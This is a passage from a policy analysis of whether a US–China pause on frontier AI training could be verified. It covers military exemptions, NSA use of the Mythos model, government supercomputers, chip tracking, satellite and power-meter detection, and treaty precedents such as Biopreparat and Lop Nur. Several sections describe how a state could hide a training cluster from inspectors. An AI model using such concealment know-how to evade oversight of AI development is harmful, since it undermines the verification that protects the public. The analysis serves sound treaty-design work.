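The dispute showed that a company can refuse military terms and that the Pentagon can replace it in about six months. The press also reported in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. If a pause exempted contractors, a laboratory that declined exempt work might therefore lose it to a rival or be pressured to do it anyway. Without that exemption, the Pentagon would have no rival supplier to turn to.

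### Mythos at the National Security Agency

Although the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, it kept using Anthropic's Mythos after the ban. Its senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

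Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits on the model, even though Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The agency's fight for Mythos is probably the best public evidence that it had no equally good model of its own in the summer of 2026. An agency with a secret equivalent would have had little reason to fight for a product that its own department had blacklisted. It could conceivably have bought Mythos as cover, but that seems unlikely because the row drew attention to its hacking programme.

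The episode is less reassuring about a pause, because it suggests the agency would ask for a written exemption. Officials who regarded losing one company's model as disarmament would probably not want to stop receiving better ones while they suspected China of cheating.

### Training on classified data

When an agency runs a model on secret documents, the model does not normally learn from them, because the numbers set during its training stay fixed. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and it wanted to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

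Such training would take little computation by frontier standards. Suppose a company continued training a trillion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of classified text, roughly 75 billion words. By the usual estimate, this would take at most 6 × 10¹² × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a very large run. A thousand H100s at half speed would finish in two weeks. MIRI's strict draft treaty would forbid this, because it caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its ceiling for new training runs. Under a looser agreement that limited only very large runs, nobody would need permission for it.

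An adapted model might be much more useful to an analyst because it would draw on the agency's own reports and sensor data. It probably would not become much better at reasoning or hacking in general, so adapting models does little to replace frontier training.

### Computers the government owns

The Energy Department's laboratories have the largest computers that the US government openly owns. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each of which roughly matches an H100 at the low-precision arithmetic used in training. The table compares it with two other government machines and a commercial site, for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at half of peak speed. The capacities are rough estimates from the chips' published specifications.

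| Computer | H100-equivalents | Time for one very large run |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 14,000 | more than 4 years |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 | 17 months |
| Solstice, Argonne (announced October 2025) | 250,000 | 3 months |
| Commercial site drawing one gigawatt | 700,000 | 1 month |

El Capitan could in principle train a frontier model during a two-year pause, but the weapons laboratories would have to give up most of their simulations for a year and a half. The government would also need computing for trial runs. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments, not for the final training of models it released.

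The national laboratories have some experience with training large models. Oak Ridge researchers tested methods for training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of the Frontier supercomputer's chips, though they did not train one to completion. The weapons laboratories turned to OpenAI for language models to use in classified work. In January 2025 the company agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

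Solstice, a planned machine that the Energy Department announced with Nvidia and Oracle, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts, including capacity for Secret and Top Secret work. Amazon would own this frontier-scale capacity but reserve it for the government, so whether an exemption for "state-run computers" covered it would depend on the drafting.

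The intelligence agencies' secret computing capacity is harder to judge. In 2021 the NSA hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply high-performance computing for up to $2 billion over ten years. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips alone would cost $3 billion, so that contract was too small to buy a modern frontier cluster, though other contracts might exist.

These figures allow a better estimate of how fast an exempt government programme could go. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, which would mean that speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. Suppose that a leading company does its research on a one-gigawatt site with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. A programme with all of El Capitan, which has the equivalent of 44,000, would run at √(44/700), or about a quarter of the company's speed. One with all of Solstice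 would run at about 60 per cent.

Over a two-year halt that stopped all Chinese training, those speeds would widen the American lead by about 6 and 14 months. The earlier illustration of an exemption limited to state-run computers assumed a tenth of race speed and gave only 2.4 months. The new figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because they extend a guess well beyond its intended range and assume that the government could assemble a team as good as a leading company's. Still, even a narrow exemption would allow considerably more AI development as the government finished its new machines.

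### Reasons for suspicion

China's September statements contain little about how Washington handles unreleased models, so Beijing's view of this has to be inferred. A cautious Chinese planner would find many reasons to worry.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. Developers can ask whether a model still under development falls within it, and the answer depends on a classified benchmark, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. In August the administration told company executives that the aim was to ensure new models could not help people make biological weapons or break into classified American systems. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details.

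The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. It wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). Of those records, 28 were messages to AI laboratories about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

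The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a "secret, de facto licensing system". It concerns the release of models, and nothing public suggests that it also organises training, but it gives Washington early knowledge of what the companies have built. If officials persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model, a Chinese planner could not tell whether the NSA was using it anyway. The White House has also announced a separate accord, also voluntary, with six AI companies on their internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

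On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

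According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA had called three days earlier for a faster move to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and for some time, possibly months, it may have known of flaws that Beijing did not. China's own public-key standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves, as many Western systems do, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the flaws affect it.

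The same events are also evidence against the most suspicious interpretation. Washington reduced the value of any attack on the vulnerable systems by urging everyone to replace them. A government that cared only about spying would have had reason to keep quiet for longer. Even so, if the flaws prove usable, an agency that had stored encrypted messages could still read them later.

The more lasting problem for a pause is that the companies have models that outsiders have never tested. American agencies could hold or obtain several of these on the day a halt began. If the NSA started using one a year later, the agency's sudden improvement would look to Beijing much like the result of secret training, even though the company had finished the model before the deadline. That could persuade China to leave the pause when the United States had in fact complied.

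### Why a secret programme would be hard to run

A covert frontier run would need people the government does not employ. The NSA has many skilled mathematicians and programmers, but the presence of embedded Anthropic engineers suggests that even it needs outside help to use a frontier model well. Most civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, far less than leading laboratories pay senior researchers. Clearances normally require US citizenship, and some of Mythos's inventors lost access to it when Washington briefly cut off foreigners.

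Secrecy would also depend on a workforce that has shown it will speak out. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing. A signatory ordered to continue training in secret would have a strong motive to talk to a journalist. Much of what the public knows about the NSA and Mythos came from current and former officials who talked to journalists. The people running the programme would also have to explain where thousands of idle chips and well-known researchers had gone.

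A secret programme might not leak, however. The warrantless interception programme under President Bush stayed out of the newspapers for four years. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept the cryptographic weaknesses they had discovered from the public until the government was ready. But presumably few people knew of those weaknesses, while a frontier training programme would involve hundreds of engineers, suppliers and builders.

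Congress's control of spending protects it from being deceived by the agencies, but does not give Beijing the same protection. A frontier programme would cost billions of dollars, and an agency would struggle to spend that much without the intelligence committees noticing. But those committees meet in secret and could approve the programme. Congress funded the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, for three decades before the government officially acknowledged in 1992 that it existed.

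### Which way of carrying on is most likely

Secret work within the limits, mainly running and adapting existing models, is close to certain, because the agencies already do most of it.

A written exemption covering contractors is the most plausible way for the agencies to get new frontier models. It matches how the Pentagon buys AI now, it needs no new government laboratory, and officials could defend it in public as a response to Chinese cheating. An exemption limited to government computers would be much less useful today, because the government laboratories' machines are small by commercial standards and already have other work.

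A covert programme in breach of an agreement looks least likely, at least in the first year or two. The agencies lack the staff, most publicly known government computers are too small, and the companies that have the staff and computers would have to take part. A president who wanted new military models could get them far more easily by refusing to sign or insisting on the military exemption.

That ranking could change. If the government completes Solstice and fills Amazon's classified data centres with AI chips, it will no longer need to borrow a company's computers, but it will still need a laboratory's researchers. Bringing those researchers and the laboratory's unreleased models under government control, as some advocates of a national AI project want, would remove that obstacle too. Strong evidence that China was cheating would probably matter most, because it would give the officials,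 engineers and members of Congress who might otherwise expose an American programme a reason to protect it.

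## Whether a secret training run could be found

The longer a secret programme ran undiscovered, the further behind the country that had stopped training would fall. In the earlier illustration, an American programme that Beijing never found widened the gap four times as much as one it found after six months. How soon a programme would be found depends mainly on how many chips it used, because large numbers of chips need power, cooling and suppliers that outsiders can look for.

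### What a large run leaves to be seen

Scher and colleagues write that one H100 AI chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Almost all of that power becomes heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs a substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

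*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellite analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and can fit into 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but it needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

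Construction gives observers more time to notice a site, since even the fastest builds take months. Builds also need many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of the companies that supply those parts, and using infrared images to choose sites for inspection. It warns that these methods would work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security.

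Chip purchases may be the best evidence of a secret training run. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but not a reassuring one, because if each missing chip matched an H100, a tenth of them could complete a very large run in about four months.

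Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites. Scher and Thiergart still recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and covert sites may be hard to spot. Inspectors could start counting chips in person now. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering, and most of the other techniques in the survey need years of development.

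### Cluster size and training time

Scher and colleagues think clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft treaty. Dividing the work among more chips would take less time.

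| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of finding it | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably findable | 1 day | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years | 320 years |

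The times are based on each chip performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a rate Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. If the chips worked with longer, more precise numbers, the runs would take about twice as long.

A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in 12 days, probably before anyone noticed it. But that run would use only about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024. Current frontier models take far more. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish a run of 10²⁷ operations within a two-year halt, a secret programme would need about 16,000 H100-equivalents running the whole time, plus more chips for the trial runs beforehand.

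A high limit on training compute is easier to enforce than a low one. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A government that broke the highest limit would need a site that satellites can probably see, while one that broke the lowest could use equipment that looks much like an ordinary company's computer room. But a limit of 10²⁷ would allow companies and militaries to keep training models about as large as today's.

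The estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents is the smallest cluster satellites can reliably detect rests on thin evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from one piece of open research, in which a computer program sorted satellite images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the program was looking at sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

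### What an undiscovered programme could achieve

The number of chips limits how quickly a hidden programme could advance. By the square-root estimate used earlier for government computers, a hidden programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would move at √(10/700), or 12 per cent, of the speed of a company with 700,000. Over a two-year halt, it would gain about three months on China if China had stopped. A programme with 100,000 would move at 38 per cent of the company's speed and gain about nine months.

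These may be overestimates. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together, assumes a steeper slowdown when AI systems do most of the research, with a tenfold cut in computing power slowing progress about sixfold. Extending that guess in the same way reduces the gains to about one month and five months.

The earlier illustration assumed an American programme running at two-fifths of race speed. Under the more generous guess, that would take about 110,000 H100-equivalents, and a site that large would be hard to hide. A programme small enough to have a good chance of staying hidden would gain far less. This should make Beijing somewhat less afraid of a covert programme, but it makes a written exemption look worse by comparison, because exempt chips would not need to be hidden.

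### How long detection would take

The fastest published detection time applies to a site that inspectors already monitor. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, separate from the chips, that can detect this rhythm when an operator claims to be only running existing models for users. Over a long run, it caught most of the disguised training within a day. But the meter works only where the owner lets someone install it, so it cannot find an undeclared site.

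Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for finding chip clusters after an agreement. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the remaining clusters above 16 would take about two years. The timetable depends on each government searching its own territory honestly. It would work well for finding computers that a university had forgotten to register, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the government itself were hiding chips.

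Published estimates for a programme that a government deliberately hides cover how many chips it could keep, not how many months it would last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China, with a year to prepare and against a competent American search, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The upper figure is far above the level that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide. The two estimates can both be right, because Washington might strongly suspect a site long before it had unambiguous evidence.

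Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who helped to write parts of the plan, is more optimistic. It says investigators could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5 per cent. But Chinese planners would worry well before an American advantage became decisive, since a lead of a few months matters in hacking. The AI Futures Project says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its team members had different intuitions about them.

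The time available to investigators depends on the size of the cluster and of the training run. They would have about four months to stop 10,000 chips from completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the same chips would give them three years, but models saved partway through training could already be useful.

### People who could reveal a programme

A secret programme also needs people with rare skills. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track a group that size, partly by noticing where its members work and whether they have stopped publishing. Technicians who install cooling systems, hardware sellers and data centre staff would also know about a large site.

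Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier research, including interviews, searches of premises, undercover operations and automated reviews of companies' code. Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best for finding covert projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family, which would matter greatly to someone working inside a Chinese programme.

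A ban would probably discourage many researchers as well. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though this depends on people believing that governments will enforce the ban. A state programme would lose fewer staff than a company would, because it could offer them legal protection and tell them that the other side was cheating.

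Secret training may also come to involve fewer people. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which would leave fewer staff who could talk to journalists or apply for asylum. Scher warns that once AI can do most of this work, a secret project would need little besides chips. A pause on training would let an agency keep running the models it already has, so evidence from insiders could become scarcer during the pause even if nobody trained anything new. Outsiders would then have to rely more on finding the chips.

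### Why better algorithms weaken the limits

The table gives the cluster sizes needed to train a model today. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. The site would shrink from one that is easy to spot by satellite to one that might be missed, with no change in the treaty or the inspectors' methods.

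Progress in reducing the computation needed for training is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, as much as roughly two years of normal progress. If a secret laboratory made a comparable discovery, inspectors would have little warning that their limits had become too loose.

A pause could ban research, but satellites couldn't detect most of it. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had worked out about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method would reliably find every cluster that small.

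Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important techniques help only at large scale. A laboratory that wanted to use its discoveries would eventually have to test them on a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, since these could be a sign of secret research. They could also test finished models for improvements that the permitted work does not explain.

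Neither check works if the research and the training both take place in an unmonitored military centre. An exemption would make such a centre legal, and its discoveries could spread to other agencies and contractors while civilian inspectors saw nothing unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that negotiators would have to lower the threshold over time as algorithms improve. Each reduction would extend the rules to smaller clusters, which inspectors would have more trouble finding.

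Better methods of dividing a training run among separate sites would make a secret run harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might therefore have to monitor clusters of only a few thousand chips, even if each was far too small to train a frontier model alone.

### Why military sites are a harder case

Armed forces have legitimate reasons to hide buildings, guard them and fill them with computers. The National Security Agency opened a large data centre in Utah more than a decade ago, long before frontier training existed. The site reportedly needs 65 MW, which would be enough for about 50,000 H100s. A Chinese analyst could see the cooling equipment in satellite images, but not whether the agency had replaced its old computers with AI chips.

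American analysts have the same difficulty with China. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suspects that a huge new military complex near Beijing could hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in a preliminary review, but adds that a Chinese government committed to such a programme would try to conceal it. No amount of negative evidence can end a suspicion based on that reasoning, and a Chinese analyst could reason the same way about Utah.

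A halt without exemptions would make these sites easier to judge. Under MIRI's draft, any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would break the agreement, so investigators who found one would not need to know what it was computing. Under a military exemption, they could not prove a violation without knowing this, and they can't learn it from outside.

Satellite images could not provide an accurate count of the chips at an exempt site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that its model can overestimate or underestimate a site's cooling capacity by a factor of two. If the Pentagon declared 20,000 chips and the images suggested 20,000, the true number might still be 40,000. The extra 20,000 chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

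Commercial data centres near an exempt site would make a secret training run harder to find. Chips, engineers and models could move between the sites, and a contractor might use one building for both exempt and commercial work.

Power meters might help if the armed forces agreed to install them, but perhaps less than at a commercial site. Nuclear weapons simulations, like AI training, run thousands of chips in sync, so their electricity use could look similar and cause false alarms.

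Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes have bought their chips through traceable channels, and propose that international inspectors check samples of the sales records. Beijing could then learn roughly how many Nvidia chips an American agency owned, but not whether the agency was using them to read documents or to train a model.

### What China could see of the United States

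American companies build their data centres fairly openly. They need permits and announce their investments to shareholders, and local newspapers report on the projects. Epoch AI combines permits with satellite images in a public database that estimates the power, cost and computing capacity of the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which are often incomplete. Chinese analysts can use all of these sources without spying.

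Less is publicly known about sites below 100 MW. Epoch AI told 404 Media that its search could miss many of them and that together they might hold a significant amount of AI computing power. A 50 MW site could hold nearly 40,000 H100s, more than twice the number needed to finish a very large training run in two years.

China can also buy satellite images or take its own. Planet Labs, an American company, operates more than 200 small satellites and can photograph any place on Earth every day. Asia Times reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, applied AI to commercial images during the war with Iran and cut the time needed to produce military intelligence from days to hours. Data centres are much easier to monitor than ships or aircraft because they stay in one place.

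Beijing may learn more from spies than from satellites. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that security at frontier laboratories is far from adequate against hostile states. It also says that many of the laboratories' researchers are Chinese nationals and that the Communist Party is known to pressure people through family and financial ties. The report does not establish how many researchers, if any, have passed on secrets. Greg Allen, an independent expert quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, also thinks Chinese intelligence services have the advantage over American AI companies.

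If an American company secretly continued training during a pause, Chinese intelligence would have a reasonable chance of finding out. Americans see this exposure to spying as a weakness, but it could help to reassure Beijing. The chance of detection would be lower if the government moved the work to a classified site staffed only by citizens with security clearances. Better security at the companies, which Washington wants for good reasons, would also make it harder for Beijing to check on them.

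### What the United States could see of China

China has fewer independent journalists than the United States and no courts that would force its government to release military records, but outsiders can still learn a good deal about its AI infrastructure. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of Chinese AI data centres and analyses the organisations behind them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

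Those records cover only part of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000.

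China also makes its own AI chips, and American investigators cannot check Huawei's sales records as easily as Nvidia's. The US government has spy satellites and intercepted communications that private researchers lack, but the public does not know how well these work for monitoring data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which suggests it doubts their current methods are good enough.

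China can probably see more of the American civilian AI industry than the United States can see of China's, while each knows little about the other's classified computers. China's better view might not make it feel safer, because the United States has many more chips.

The smuggled chips could cause trouble early in an agreement. MIRI's draft would require each country to submit a list of its clusters within 120 days. If Beijing included the smuggled chips, it would admit to a trade that Washington regards as illegal. If it left them out, the Americans would find hundreds of thousands fewer chips than they expected and might conclude that China had a secret training programme, even if the missing chips were only running chatbots.

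## What past agreements show about military exemptions and hidden programmes

No government has agreed to pause frontier training, so the closest evidence on exemptions and cheating comes from weapons treaties. Their record is better than the five cases below suggest. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks. Under one Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. In the five cases, such a check was missing, came too late or was disputed. Fujimoto and Benz add that no comparable physical measurement can reveal whether an AI system is harmful.

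### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, committed every member to do the same but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, but in the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that made some real medical products and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

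The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly the next year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain and described the network. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

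A large workforce therefore does not guarantee a leak, at least in a police state. This supports American fears about a Chinese covert programme more than Chinese fears about an American one. But an AI programme on the scale of Biopreparat would be much harder to disguise as a medical business. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, while a large cluster of AI chips is a visible industrial site.

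The American record under the same convention matters more to Beijing. The United States gave up its offensive programme, but the convention allows protective work, and American agencies secretly relied on that exemption. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could. *The New York Times* revealed the projects in September 2001. Government lawyers had considered them legal, but some arms control experts thought they came too close to violating the convention. Under a pause that exempted defensive research, an agency could likewise train a dangerous model to learn what China might be able to build, and Beijing would find that hard to distinguish from ordinary development.

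The Soviet side also misjudged the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States had a secret offensive programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to tell Moscow about a biological programme that did not exist. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons, so suspicion was probably not the main cause of their cheating. But the suspicion gave the people running the programme a justification, and the convention gave them no way to check whether it was correct.

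### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test ban shows how governments can exempt an activity because they can't agree on how to inspect it. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not seismologists' figures, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

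The gap between three and seven visits a year mattered little technically, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year and that one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it with seven visits (7 ÷ 50) and a 6 per cent chance with three. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but either number of visits would work mainly by deterring cheating.

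The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Both countries then moved their testing underground. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, put the total number of American tests at 1,054, and well over half of them came after the treaty. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996.

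How much of a failure this was depends on the aim. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. A pause that exempted military training runs might similarly keep dangerous models away from the public while the most capable ones continued to improve out of public view.

The most useful part of the Partial Test Ban Treaty's history for AI negotiators is probably China's reaction in 1963. Beijing had not yet tested a bomb, and it denounced the treaty as "a big fraud" that would preserve the leading nuclear powers' monopoly. It tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty's terms were formally equal, but the powers that had already carried out hundreds of tests could more easily give up the banned kinds. China could raise the same objection to an AI pause that exempted both militaries, given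 the American lead in chips. China has much more to lose from staying outside an agreement today than it did in 1963, but it also has far more influence over the terms.

AI training is easier to inspect than nuclear testing in one respect, because a large training run lasts for months and an explosion is over in an instant. If inspectors had 50 suspicious data centres to check instead of the 50 tremors, seven visits a year would cover 14 of them during a two-year pause, or 28 per cent, and three a year would cover 12 per cent. Inspectors could also return to a site. But finding the right building would not be enough if a military exemption allowed some training there.

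### The alleged test at Lop Nur

On paper, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty extended the ban to underground tests, but Washington and Beijing are now arguing over whether China has broken it. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations. It came more than five and a half years after the alleged test, though the State Department had reported "concerns" about Chinese activity in 2019.

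DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies which found that decoupling can reduce the apparent size of a test by a factor of 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a 300-ton explosion in hard rock would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur, the test site in western China, suits decoupling, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

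The public evidence is inconclusive. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations, said they had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. It could not determine their cause because they were far below the level the network can identify as explosions, about 500 tonnes of TNT. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change at the tunnels they examined, but Lop Nur is large and they had only two images. American officials have been more confident. Christopher Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague, said that data from a station in Kazakhstan were consistent with a single explosion and did not look like a typical mining blast, according to fnnews (2026).

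Beijing called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. That suspicion was not unreasonable, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement immediately before accusing China. A government can use an accusation that nobody can settle to justify abandoning its own restraint. The same could easily happen in an AI pause if one side suspected the other of hiding a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably.

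The treaty provides for on-site inspections of disputed events, but only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. By not ratifying it, both governments have helped block the inspections that could test their own claims. According to Yeaw, Beijing also rejected a proposal for a seismic station as close to Lop Nur as a comparable one is to the Nevada test site. An AI agreement that promised inspections at a later stage could likewise leave the parties unable to check the first accusations, when they would have the least experience of working together.

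Another difficulty is defining a nuclear test. Liang writes that the treaty's negotiators all understood it to prohibit any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, but Rodgers and Bermudez say that governments never agreed on a definition and that the boundary is technically hard to draw. A computation limit for AI, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, is easier to state, but negotiators would still have to decide how to count several smaller runs that build on one another.

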